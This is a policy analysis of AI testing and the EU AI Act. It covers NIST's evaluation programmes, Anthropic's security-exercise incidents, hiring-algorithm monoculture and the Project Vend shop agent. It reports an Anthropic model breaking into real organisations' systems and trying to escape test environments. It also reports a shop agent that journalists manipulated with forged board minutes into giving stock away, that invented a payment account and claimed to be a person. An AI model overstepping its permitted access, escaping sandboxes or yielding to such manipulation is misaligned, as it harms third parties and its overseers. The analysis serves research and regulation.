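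Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. One of the eight prompts requested burgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which makes the last explanation somewhat plausible. The pilot cannot establish which explanation is correct. If the script was unrealistic, the bad score was largely a false alarm, but if users overlooked real problems, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the application is safe.

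The television chatbot's results make this second possibility plausible. The typical field tester reported no spoilers, yet annotators gave the same level of testing a score of 3.26 for broken guardrails. A tester who has never watched a series may not recognise a spoiler. Or the annotators may have penalised the chatbot for withholding information it was allowed to give, which would fit the testers' middling ratings for completeness.

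The annotators' judgements were not clear-cut either. When asked whether a guardrail had failed, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. NIST also published a smaller, "calibrated" set of judgements, in which 49 of 267 (18%) were violations, compared with 29% of the definite answers in the larger set. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the gap does not measure error. But if annotators often struggle to decide whether a chatbot has spoiled a plot, they will probably find it harder to judge whether a sentence about a job applicant is unfair.

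### Limits of size and stakes

Nineteen field testers can easily miss a problem. If a fault affects one user in twenty, there is about a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that none of the nineteen would encounter it, even if they all tested the same application. For a fault that affects one user in a hundred, the chance of missing it is 83%, and NIST would need about 300 testers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. NIST had expected that full field tests might involve several thousand people over multiple sessions, with control groups.

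The published scores have no margins of error, and Greenberg and colleagues rule out using them to rank models. The data support the critics' basic claim that one kind of test does not predict the results of another, but they cannot show which kind best predicts harm. The pilot recorded what people thought of the answers and what they intended to do, not what later happened to those people.

A volunteer planning a weekend trip also faces low stakes, with no manager waiting and no pile of 800 applications to get through. People may rely on a system more heavily when they are short of time, and a study of trip planning would not reveal this. Weidinger and colleagues add that some effects on users appear only after repeated use. The pilot also paired one person with one application in each session, so it covered human interaction but not systemic impact. To learn how the hiring tool works in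 practice, NIST would have to watch recruiters use it to fill real vacancies, with consequences for applicants.

NIST has since concentrated on methods. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage procedure that helps organisations design tests around their own goals. In September 2026, NIST also published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. These could help an employer test its own use of a tool. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment also covers the setting of use, but it is a written analysis and does not require a trial with users.

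### A platform for comparing models

NIST's other new testing programme takes almost the opposite approach to ARIA. On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which grades models on data that their developers have never seen. If test questions are public, a model may have been trained on them, and a high score may partly reflect memorisation. AITE avoids this by keeping the data on an isolated system. Outside organisations can supply a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models.

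The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on safety, but the announcement is mainly about how well models perform tasks. AITE is also at a very early stage. It started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, according to its road map (2026).

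AITE is designed to provide the comparisons that the ARIA pilot could not. Every model gets the same data and the same metric, and NIST plans a public leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score. NIST can also test new models as they come out, without recruiting anyone.

Some context can still enter through the data. If NIST accepted a hiring task, an employer could supply its own vacancies and old CVs and learn which models rank the CVs well. The results would not show how the vendor's instructions and settings change the ranking, or how the employer's recruiters use it. AITE could therefore help the hiring vendor choose a model, but it would not replace testing the finished tool.

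### Security tests that reached real systems

In the Anthropic incidents that prompted questions from the EU's AI Office in 2026, both a model and its setting failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account on 30 July. The company's models were doing exercises that required them to find hidden information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

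At first, Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the original three more closely, Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved in a misaligned way, meaning they acted against their developer's intentions.

The test setup contributed much to the incidents. The connection was open, and none of the instructions listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack. The models also ran without the usual filters against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It also found that the filters on one of its released products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

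To find out what the model itself contributed to the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given the same evidence without the task's history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

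Anthropic then put several models through a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Such a large difference is hard to attribute to the surroundings, because the models went through the same kind of exercise. The percentages are a weaker guide to behaviour in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly judged the environment to be fake.

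Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it had little to gain from this conclusion, since a configuration error would have been a less embarrassing explanation. It has also agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

Both sides of the debate can use this case. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This supports the critics, because the fault appeared in a setting that the tests had left out. But Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of information about its context and discounted it, whereas the phishing argument concerns a model that cannot act safely because it lacks such information. As models work for longer and see more of their surroundings, how well they use this information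 becomes a property of the model that developers can test and train.

### The case for testing models first

Defenders of model testing can point out that testing in the setting of use is slow and hard to scale. NIST launched ARIA in May 2024 and published the pilot's results in November 2025. Developers released several generations of models in those eighteen months, so the findings probably describe applications that have since changed. Greenberg and colleagues note that studies with human participants can require substantial investment before they produce results. Singapore AISI considers human evaluation the most reliable option but finds that it does not scale easily and that results from different deployments are hard to compare. If the hiring vendor had 300 customers and recruited only nineteen testers for each, it would need 5,700 people, and it might have to repeat the tests when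 the underlying model changed.

A weakness in a model can also appear in many products that use it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to cross boundaries outside security exercises as well as in them. In simulated software and data tasks that it could not complete within the rules, the model tried to get out of its test environment in about 60% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. A developer that finds and fixes such a tendency helps every customer, including those that would never have tested for it.

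Training seems to reduce the tendency. Anthropic compared the released model, Claude Mythos 5, with a version trained more on tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic had removed some of these tasks from the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake. Its tests at the time had detected only a small decline in alignment, so they did not prevent the error.

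Testing in context can also be cheaper than the ARIA pilot. The retailer's name-swapping test, for example, needs no volunteers. The retailer would still have to study how its store managers use the ranking, but it could do this less often than the name-swapping test, since the managers' behaviour is likely to change more slowly than the software.

Developers can also turn a failure in one setting into a standard test for later models. For example, Anthropic now tests models before each release on a misconfigured security exercise that has no permitted solution.

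## Harm from several systems together: a price loop, the 2010 flash crash and shared hiring software

A developer that knows which model failed can turn the failure into a standard test, as Anthropic did. But in the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that each did roughly what its owner wanted. Together, the programs pushed the price of a biology textbook above $23 million.

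### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how two sellers priced *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. When Eisen's laboratory needed another copy, Amazon listed 15 used ones from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

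Both rules made some commercial sense. The first seller presumably wanted to have the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy the other copy if a customer placed an order, so it had to charge more than that copy cost. But one full round of updates multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is an increase of about 27% a day. The multipliers fit the prices closely. If profnath charged $1,730,045.91, they put bordeebook's copy at $3,536,674 two rounds later, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

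The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Nobody knows what price the loop started from, but if it was also $134.97, the number of rounds to the peak is

n = ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 134.97) ÷ ln(1.268) ≈ 51

or about seven weeks. After ten rounds, the book would have cost roughly $1,455, which a buyer might have put down to rarity.

Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem. Against a rival whose price stays at $100, one program sets a price of $99.83 and the other $127.06, and both then stop. Neither multiplier is wrong by itself, and prices rise without limit only if their product is above 1. If bordeebook's rival had undercut it by 25% instead of 0.17%, the price would have fallen by about 5% a round. Inferring that a group of systems is safe because each one passed its own test is an example of the fallacy of composition,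 the assumption that whatever is true of each part must be true of the whole.

Reviewing either program alone could still have prevented the absurd price. Neither had a price cap, and an assessor could have asked for one without knowing about the other seller. The loop also did little harm, since buyers could get a used copy for under $40.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A year earlier, conventional trading programs, not modern AI, had caused far more trouble in American financial markets. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by about 1,000 points within minutes. Nearly $1 trillion in market value disappeared, though most of it then came back.

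The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the US share regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. Their staffs released the official findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the central passages of those findings and also analyses individual trading accounts. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract, then worth about $50,000, on the S&P 500 share index.

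| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for its shares |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level early in the day, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
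| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini stabilises and starts to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | Investors make over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier price |

The fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged an extra 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program could sell 900 more in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within very short periods, were among the first buyers, but they had little capacity to hold the contracts. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

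Kirilenko and colleagues compared how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices during the crash and on the three days before it, and found that the relationship did not change. A firm that had tested its program earlier that week would have seen much the same behaviour on 6 May, even though the market around it had changed. Slower intermediaries, which the researchers call Market Makers, did behave differently during the crash.

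#### What set it off

In the official account, the large sale triggered the crash in an already nervous market. CME, which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume. That percentage understates the sale's importance, because a contract adds to volume again each time an intermediary resells it. The sale was the largest net change in position by any trader that year. How aggressively the program sold was also disputed. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never submitted orders that would execute at once, but later research cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that about half its orders were market orders, which do.

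In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that his program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash and placed sell orders worth $170 million to over $200 million, or 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. The court found that he had contributed to the extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

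UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016) summarises research by Eric Aldrich and Greg Laughlin. They accept that Sarao was spoofing but argue that the crash could have happened without him. They side with the official account and add that reports of trades reached the market up to 90 seconds late. The two positions are compatible, because Sarao could have made the imbalance worse without being necessary for the crash. His program's orders were gone by 2:40, five minutes before buy orders in the E-mini almost ran out.

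Nugteren uses the crash as an example of harm "with no individual system malfunctioning". This is right in the narrow sense that the fund's program followed its instructions. But a program that sells billions of dollars' worth of contracts without regard to price has a design flaw, and a reviewer could have found it without studying any other trader. The crash is therefore good evidence that interactions can turn one program's flaw into a market-wide event, but weaker evidence that harm can arise when every program is well designed.

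#### Safeguards at the level of the market

Regulators set limits that apply to everyone's trades, described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, rather than trying to certify each trading program as safe in combination with the others. In June 2010, the SEC approved five-minute pauses in trading individual shares after sharp price moves. A single erroneous trade sometimes triggered these pauses, so in May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down". It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares, the band is 5%, 10% or 20% either way, depending on the price, and it doubles around the opening and close of trading. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

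The SEC also tightened the rules for halting trading across the whole market, because the fall on 6 May had not triggered the existing ones. Under the revised rules, a one-day fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The previous thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow.

These rules work even when nobody knows which program is at fault. On 6 May, a five-second pause was enough to stabilise the E-mini. But the rules depend on exchanges that handle the trades and can stop them. Employers have no comparable exchange, and when they repeatedly reject the same person, there is no sudden fall to trigger a halt.

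### One applicant and ten employers

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable candidate 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same tool with the same settings, they make the same errors, and the probability is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an audit of one employer could not tell the two cases apart.

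Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, the employers share one error-prone judgement with probability r and otherwise decide independently:

P(all ten reject) = r × 0.1 + (1 − r) × 0.1¹⁰

If r is 0.2, the result is about 2%, or 200 million times the figure for independent errors. Even a fairly weak connection between employers' errors can therefore matter more than any one employer's error rate.

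*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* analyzes rare data on real hiring recommendations from the vendor pymetrics. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and one of the vendor's 555 models then recommends or rejects them. Few people faced the same model at two employers, but the vendor's different models tended to reject the same people. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

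The models rejected 41.8% of applicants to a position on average. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. These figures are rough because rejection rates vary between positions. The observed rates were higher than both these figures and the researchers' baseline, which accounts for each position's rejection rate. One likely reason is that pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad result could affect every application a person made in that time.

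For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the CVs to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so good recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics data show that rejections tended to fall on the same applicants, but not how many of those rejections were errors.

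The researchers also found that no applicant was rejected by every model when 495 of the vendor's models scored 939 randomly chosen applicants. Each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people do not apply for 495 jobs. In a simulation where applicants chose positions related to those they had actually applied for, they needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

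The same data show that assessing all the systems together can hide racial disparities that individual assessments would reveal. US regulators compare the rates at which an employer selects applicants from each racial group, and treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest as a sign of possible discrimination. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when the researchers examined the positions one by one, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires a bias audit, but the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, which could hide such differences.

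#### Language models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that employers often do not get independent judgements by buying tools from different vendors. The study compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

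The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with their own. When one model rated an applicant higher or lower than the researchers did, the other models tended to do the same, although people can reasonably disagree about how well a CV fits a job.

They then simulated a market of up to 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job.

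| How employers rank applicants | Share whom no employer interviews |
|---|---|
| Independently at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
| All with the same model | 75% |

The first and last figures follow from the set-up, because 0.75²⁰ is about 0.003 and employers that all use one model interview the same quarter of applicants. Using a variety of models helped a great deal but still left about one applicant in five without an interview. Some of them would have been poor candidates for this type of job by any standard, so the 20% is not an error rate.

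Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of development at which models become alike. They tested ten open models from ten companies, each both as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as a post-trained model, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model was given a vacancy and two candidates and had to choose one to interview. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. With 76 occupations, ten pairs of candidates for each, eight versions of every pair and 20 repetitions, each model made 121,600 choices.

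Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job. However, the share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the candidate's race, gender and age, with age accounting for most of the difference. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to call back older candidates, and eight of the ten models became less likely to do so.

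A vendor could find the age bias by testing its own tool with different graduation dates, but that test would not show that most of its competitors' tools had the same bias, which makes it hard for an older applicant to avoid. The experiment used fairly small models and synthetic candidates, so the percentages may not apply to the products employers buy. The mechanism is still a problem for regulators, because if each vendor improves its tool in the way an assessment encourages, the tools may become more alike and more applicants may be rejected everywhere.

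#### Does this leave more people without jobs?

Two MIT researchers argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that shared software need not exclude more people from work. Suppose three candidates compete for two jobs. If both employers rank the candidates in the same order, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had turned down. One person is left without a job, just as when the employers use different rankings. For candidates who know nothing about the rankings, the chance of being that person is one in three either way.

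This is a strong reply to the claim that shared algorithms cause unemployment. In the example of the ten employers, another applicant gets the job that the suitable candidate misses, as long as the employers fill their vacancies. But the argument is only about the number of jobs, and critics can still object to who gets them. Independent errors spread mistaken rejections across applicants and over time, while shared errors concentrate them on the same people, whose finances and health suffer from long unemployment.

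The MIT researchers also respond to the claim that monoculture is worse for disadvantaged groups. A group that one algorithm ranks low might do better or worse if employers used a variety of algorithms, depending on those algorithms' biases. Bone and colleagues provide some evidence about such biases. If eight of ten models shift against older applicants after post-training, buying from different vendors will do little to protect those applicants.

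A shared algorithm also helps regulators, because they can trace discrimination to one ranking and correct it once. The MIT researchers find a different objection more convincing, that many different algorithms pool more information than a single one of similar quality and are more likely to give unusual candidates a chance. One tool that combined several algorithms could recover much of this benefit, although the researchers are unsure whether that is practical.

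### When AI agents affect one another

Nugteren sorts the failures of interacting AI agents into three types, following a 2025 report by Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues. In *miscoordination*, agents fail to cooperate even though their goals are compatible. In *conflict*, agents with competing goals harm each other or outsiders. In *collusion*, agents cooperate at the expense of consumers, competitors or the public.

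The booksellers' programs come closest to miscoordination, since both sellers wanted to sell a book but priced themselves out of the market. The flash crash resembles conflict, in that private investors lost money when their automatic sell orders went through at very low prices. Shared hiring errors do not fit any of the three types well, because the employers' tools make the same mistakes without ever reacting to one another.

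Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this last problem "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, where it is one of six failure modes. The other five are errors that spread from agent to agent, misunderstandings in communication, agents that reinforce each other's mistakes, wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, and goals that make sense for each agent but produce a poor result overall. In summary, they write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

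Their report, for Australia's Gradient Institute, covers only agents that a single organisation controls. For example, one agent might process a new employee's paperwork, a second set up computer access and a third arrange the salary. If the first gets the start date wrong, the other two may act on the error before anyone notices. This kind of failure can therefore happen within one organisation, but separate ownership makes testing harder. A single organisation can run its agents together in a simulation, compare the results with those of simpler systems, and then give the agents real work in stages. Two competitors would have to give each other access to their agents before they could test them together in this way.

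A company that uses one model to check another's work may get less protection than the two models' separate error rates suggest. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and used them to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Research from 2024 had also shown that people can misuse models in combination even if each is safe by itself.

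Collusion can arise without messages between agents. Suppose two online shops sell the same headphones, which cost them €60 a pair. A hundred customers an hour buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. With both prices at €100, each shop earns €2,000 an hour. If one shop cuts its price to €90, it earns €3,000 an hour until the other matches it, and then each earns €1,500 an hour.

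When people update prices once a week, the shop that cuts first gains €168,000 before its rival responds. When a program matches the cut within a minute, the shop gains about €17 and then earns €500 less every hour. An agent that calculates this will leave its price at €100, and so will its rival. But in a test against a shop whose price never changes, the same agent would cut its price and look competitive. The example shows why a test of one agent could miss the problem, but it doesn't establish how often agents would behave this way, because real markets have more sellers and less predictable customers.

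### How far existing law reaches

Defenders of the single-system approach can reply that AI assessment is the wrong tool for some of these harms because other laws already address them. Nugteren, who wants the AI Act to do more about interacting agents, largely accepts this. Competition law may deal better with agents that behave like a cartel, and sector-specific rules may suit energy, healthcare and finance.

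The example from finance supports the reply best. The CFTC obtained a court order for about $38.6 million against Sarao and banned him from trading, but this took more than six years. More importantly, the SEC had approved the first trading pauses within weeks of the crash. Financial regulators could do this because they already had authority over the exchanges and did not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The official account identifies the fund's sale as the trigger, and CME considered that sale legal.

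Competition law covers only part of this problem. EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies, but lets each company adapt independently to its competitors' prices. An authority would have a case if the two headphone shops had agreed to use matching programs, or had exchanged their pricing plans through a common supplier. It would struggle to find an agreement if each shop had bought its own agent and told it only to maximise profit, even though customers would pay just as much.

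Discrimination law applies to employers' hiring decisions whether a person or a program makes them. It can be used against each biased tool, but generally through one employer at a time. If callback rates were around 50%, with a gap of 3.6 percentage points between younger and older applicants, the ratio between the groups would be about 0.93. The four-fifths rule is a test for race and sex rather than age, but by that standard no employer would attract attention, even if all of them had the same gap. US law may also become less useful here, because a 2025 presidential executive order called into question the principle that an employer can be liable for unequal results without intending them. An applicant whom ten employers reject because the same software misreads her CV may have no claim if the error has nothing to do with a protected characteristic.

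Enforcement also requires working out which system caused the harm. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues gave AI systems the records of tasks that groups of agents had failed. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts spent over 30 hours annotating the records and were uncertain about 15–30% of the cases. The experts had the full logs, whereas an investigator dealing with several companies would first have to obtain each company's logs. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but sets up no way for them to combine their findings.

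## An AI agent under the EU AI Act

The pricing and trading programs followed fixed rules that an assessor could have read. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, and what it does depends partly on the tools, permissions and instructions around its model. Critics conclude that testing the model cannot establish how the agent will behave. They add that the AI Act may put agents in the wrong class because it classifies systems by their purpose before sale. A small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office provides some evidence on the first point and a test case for the second.

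### An agent that runs a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop for Anthropic's staff. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of the instructions, which told the agent to make a profit from popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

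The agent was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for dangerous items. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

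It also spent a night and a morning writing as if it were a person. It claimed it had signed a contract at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not determine what triggered this.

Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to missing tools and loose instructions. It also suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made the agent grant requests too readily. Better software around the model could supply the missing tools, but the model would bring the same tendency to other products.

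### More tools, a manager and a newsroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent had more support. Anthropic gave it a customer database, a web browser, an inventory list showing what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added two agents, one to make branded clothing and one, nicknamed Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and set targets.

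Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the mandatory checks among the most effective changes. The clothing agent also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate.

The chief executive was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of this agent. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that models from one company tend to make the same mistakes.

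Anthropic then let outsiders try both set-ups. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in the newspaper's office. While only a few people were in the chat, the first version refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and the agent set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine and gave them away, which left it more than $1,000 in debt.

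The second version had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the chief executive. For a while it rejected discounts and odd requests. Then a journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers. The shop agent at first flagged the minutes as an apparent fraud, and the chief executive demanded confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed the minutes further, the chief executive accepted them and everything was free again.

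Gardhouse and colleagues open their article with this case and attribute the $1,000 loss, the PlayStation and the fish to the improved system. The newspaper's own account attributes all three to the first version. The correction matters because the improved version held out for some time before it failed.

The experiment gives only limited support to the system-level criticism. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and its staff were also growing tired of pestering the agent for deals, so nobody can tell how much the tools contributed. The clearest comparison is within the first version at the newspaper. The model and tools stayed the same, but as the number of customers grew and the conversation became longer, the agent went from firm refusals to giving away its stock. An assessor who tested the complete system with a few polite users could therefore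 have missed the problem too.

### Is the agent high-risk?

The shops were in San Francisco, New York and London, so the case only illustrates how the Act would work. Suppose a company sells the same agent to offices in the EU.

The agent is clearly an AI system. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. A price change or an order for a fish is such an output. The European Commission's FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing definitions cover agents, but describes the Commission's views as "only preliminary". The Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says legislators left the term out deliberately because they wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture.

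The agent would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III does not list running a snack shop. Its provider would still have to comply with the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since August 2026 and require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An agent that promises to arrive in a blue blazer could mislead people about this. But the Act would not require a conformity assessment, so nobody would have to test whether customers could talk the agent into giving everything away.

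A general office assistant is harder to classify because its seller may advertise it for any task, and the customer's staff may use it for meeting notes one day and job applications the next. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases the classification on the seller's own description. If the instructions, contracts and advertising present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's examples promote them.

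Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarification because it had been unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class by describing the agent's purpose in other terms. The rule gives sellers a strong reason to exclude hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all their material. If a customer then uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 makes the customer the provider and the seller does not have to help, so responsibility can fall on the company that knows least about how the agent works.

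*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes less clear-cut cases. In one, an HR department ranks candidates by hand but uses a general assistant to summarise their CVs, and some staff also ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. It is uncertain whether this makes the employer a provider. If the threshold for becoming a provider is low, many ordinary offices would have to carry out conformity assessments. If it is high, an assistant could strongly influence who gets an interview without anyone having assessed it for that use.

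Requiring a person to approve the agent's actions would not take it out of the high-risk class. In the Annex III part of the draft, the European Commission explains that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. It matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, which is one way to qualify for an exemption. The newspaper's experience supports this caution, because the PlayStation purchase went through in the first version even though a journalist had to approve every purchase. She was running a test and may have let it through on purpose, but a manager who approves dozens of orders a day might approve a similar purchase out of habit.

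An agent can also move into a listed area, such as recruitment, on its own. When someone at Anthropic reported thefts from the fridge, the shop agent asked that person to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. Its owners had not intended it to hire anyone. One job offer hardly makes the agent a recruitment system, but an agent with more authority might go on to compare several applicants.

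Article 25 applies when somebody modifies a system's intended purpose, and nobody has done so here. Schnurr therefore considers the article poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. A market surveillance authority could still argue that hiring was foreseeable from the agent's tools and instructions. Under the draft guidelines, this argument works best against sellers who advertise a general-purpose product, and it would be weaker against the seller of a shop agent.

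### Who is the provider?

Several companies contributed to the agent at the newspaper. If it had been a commercial product in the EU, their roles would probably have been as follows.

| Contribution | Who supplied it | Likely role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Anthropic | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Agent software, hardware and set-up | Andon Labs | Provider of the AI system |
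| Chat service and payment system | Other software companies | None, unless they supply AI themselves |
| Office, customers and daily operation | The newspaper | Deployer |

Even this is a simplification, because Anthropic designed the experiment with Andon Labs. If a product were sold under Anthropic's name, Anthropic would be the system's provider as well. Its duties as the model's developer would be separate and would not cover the agent.

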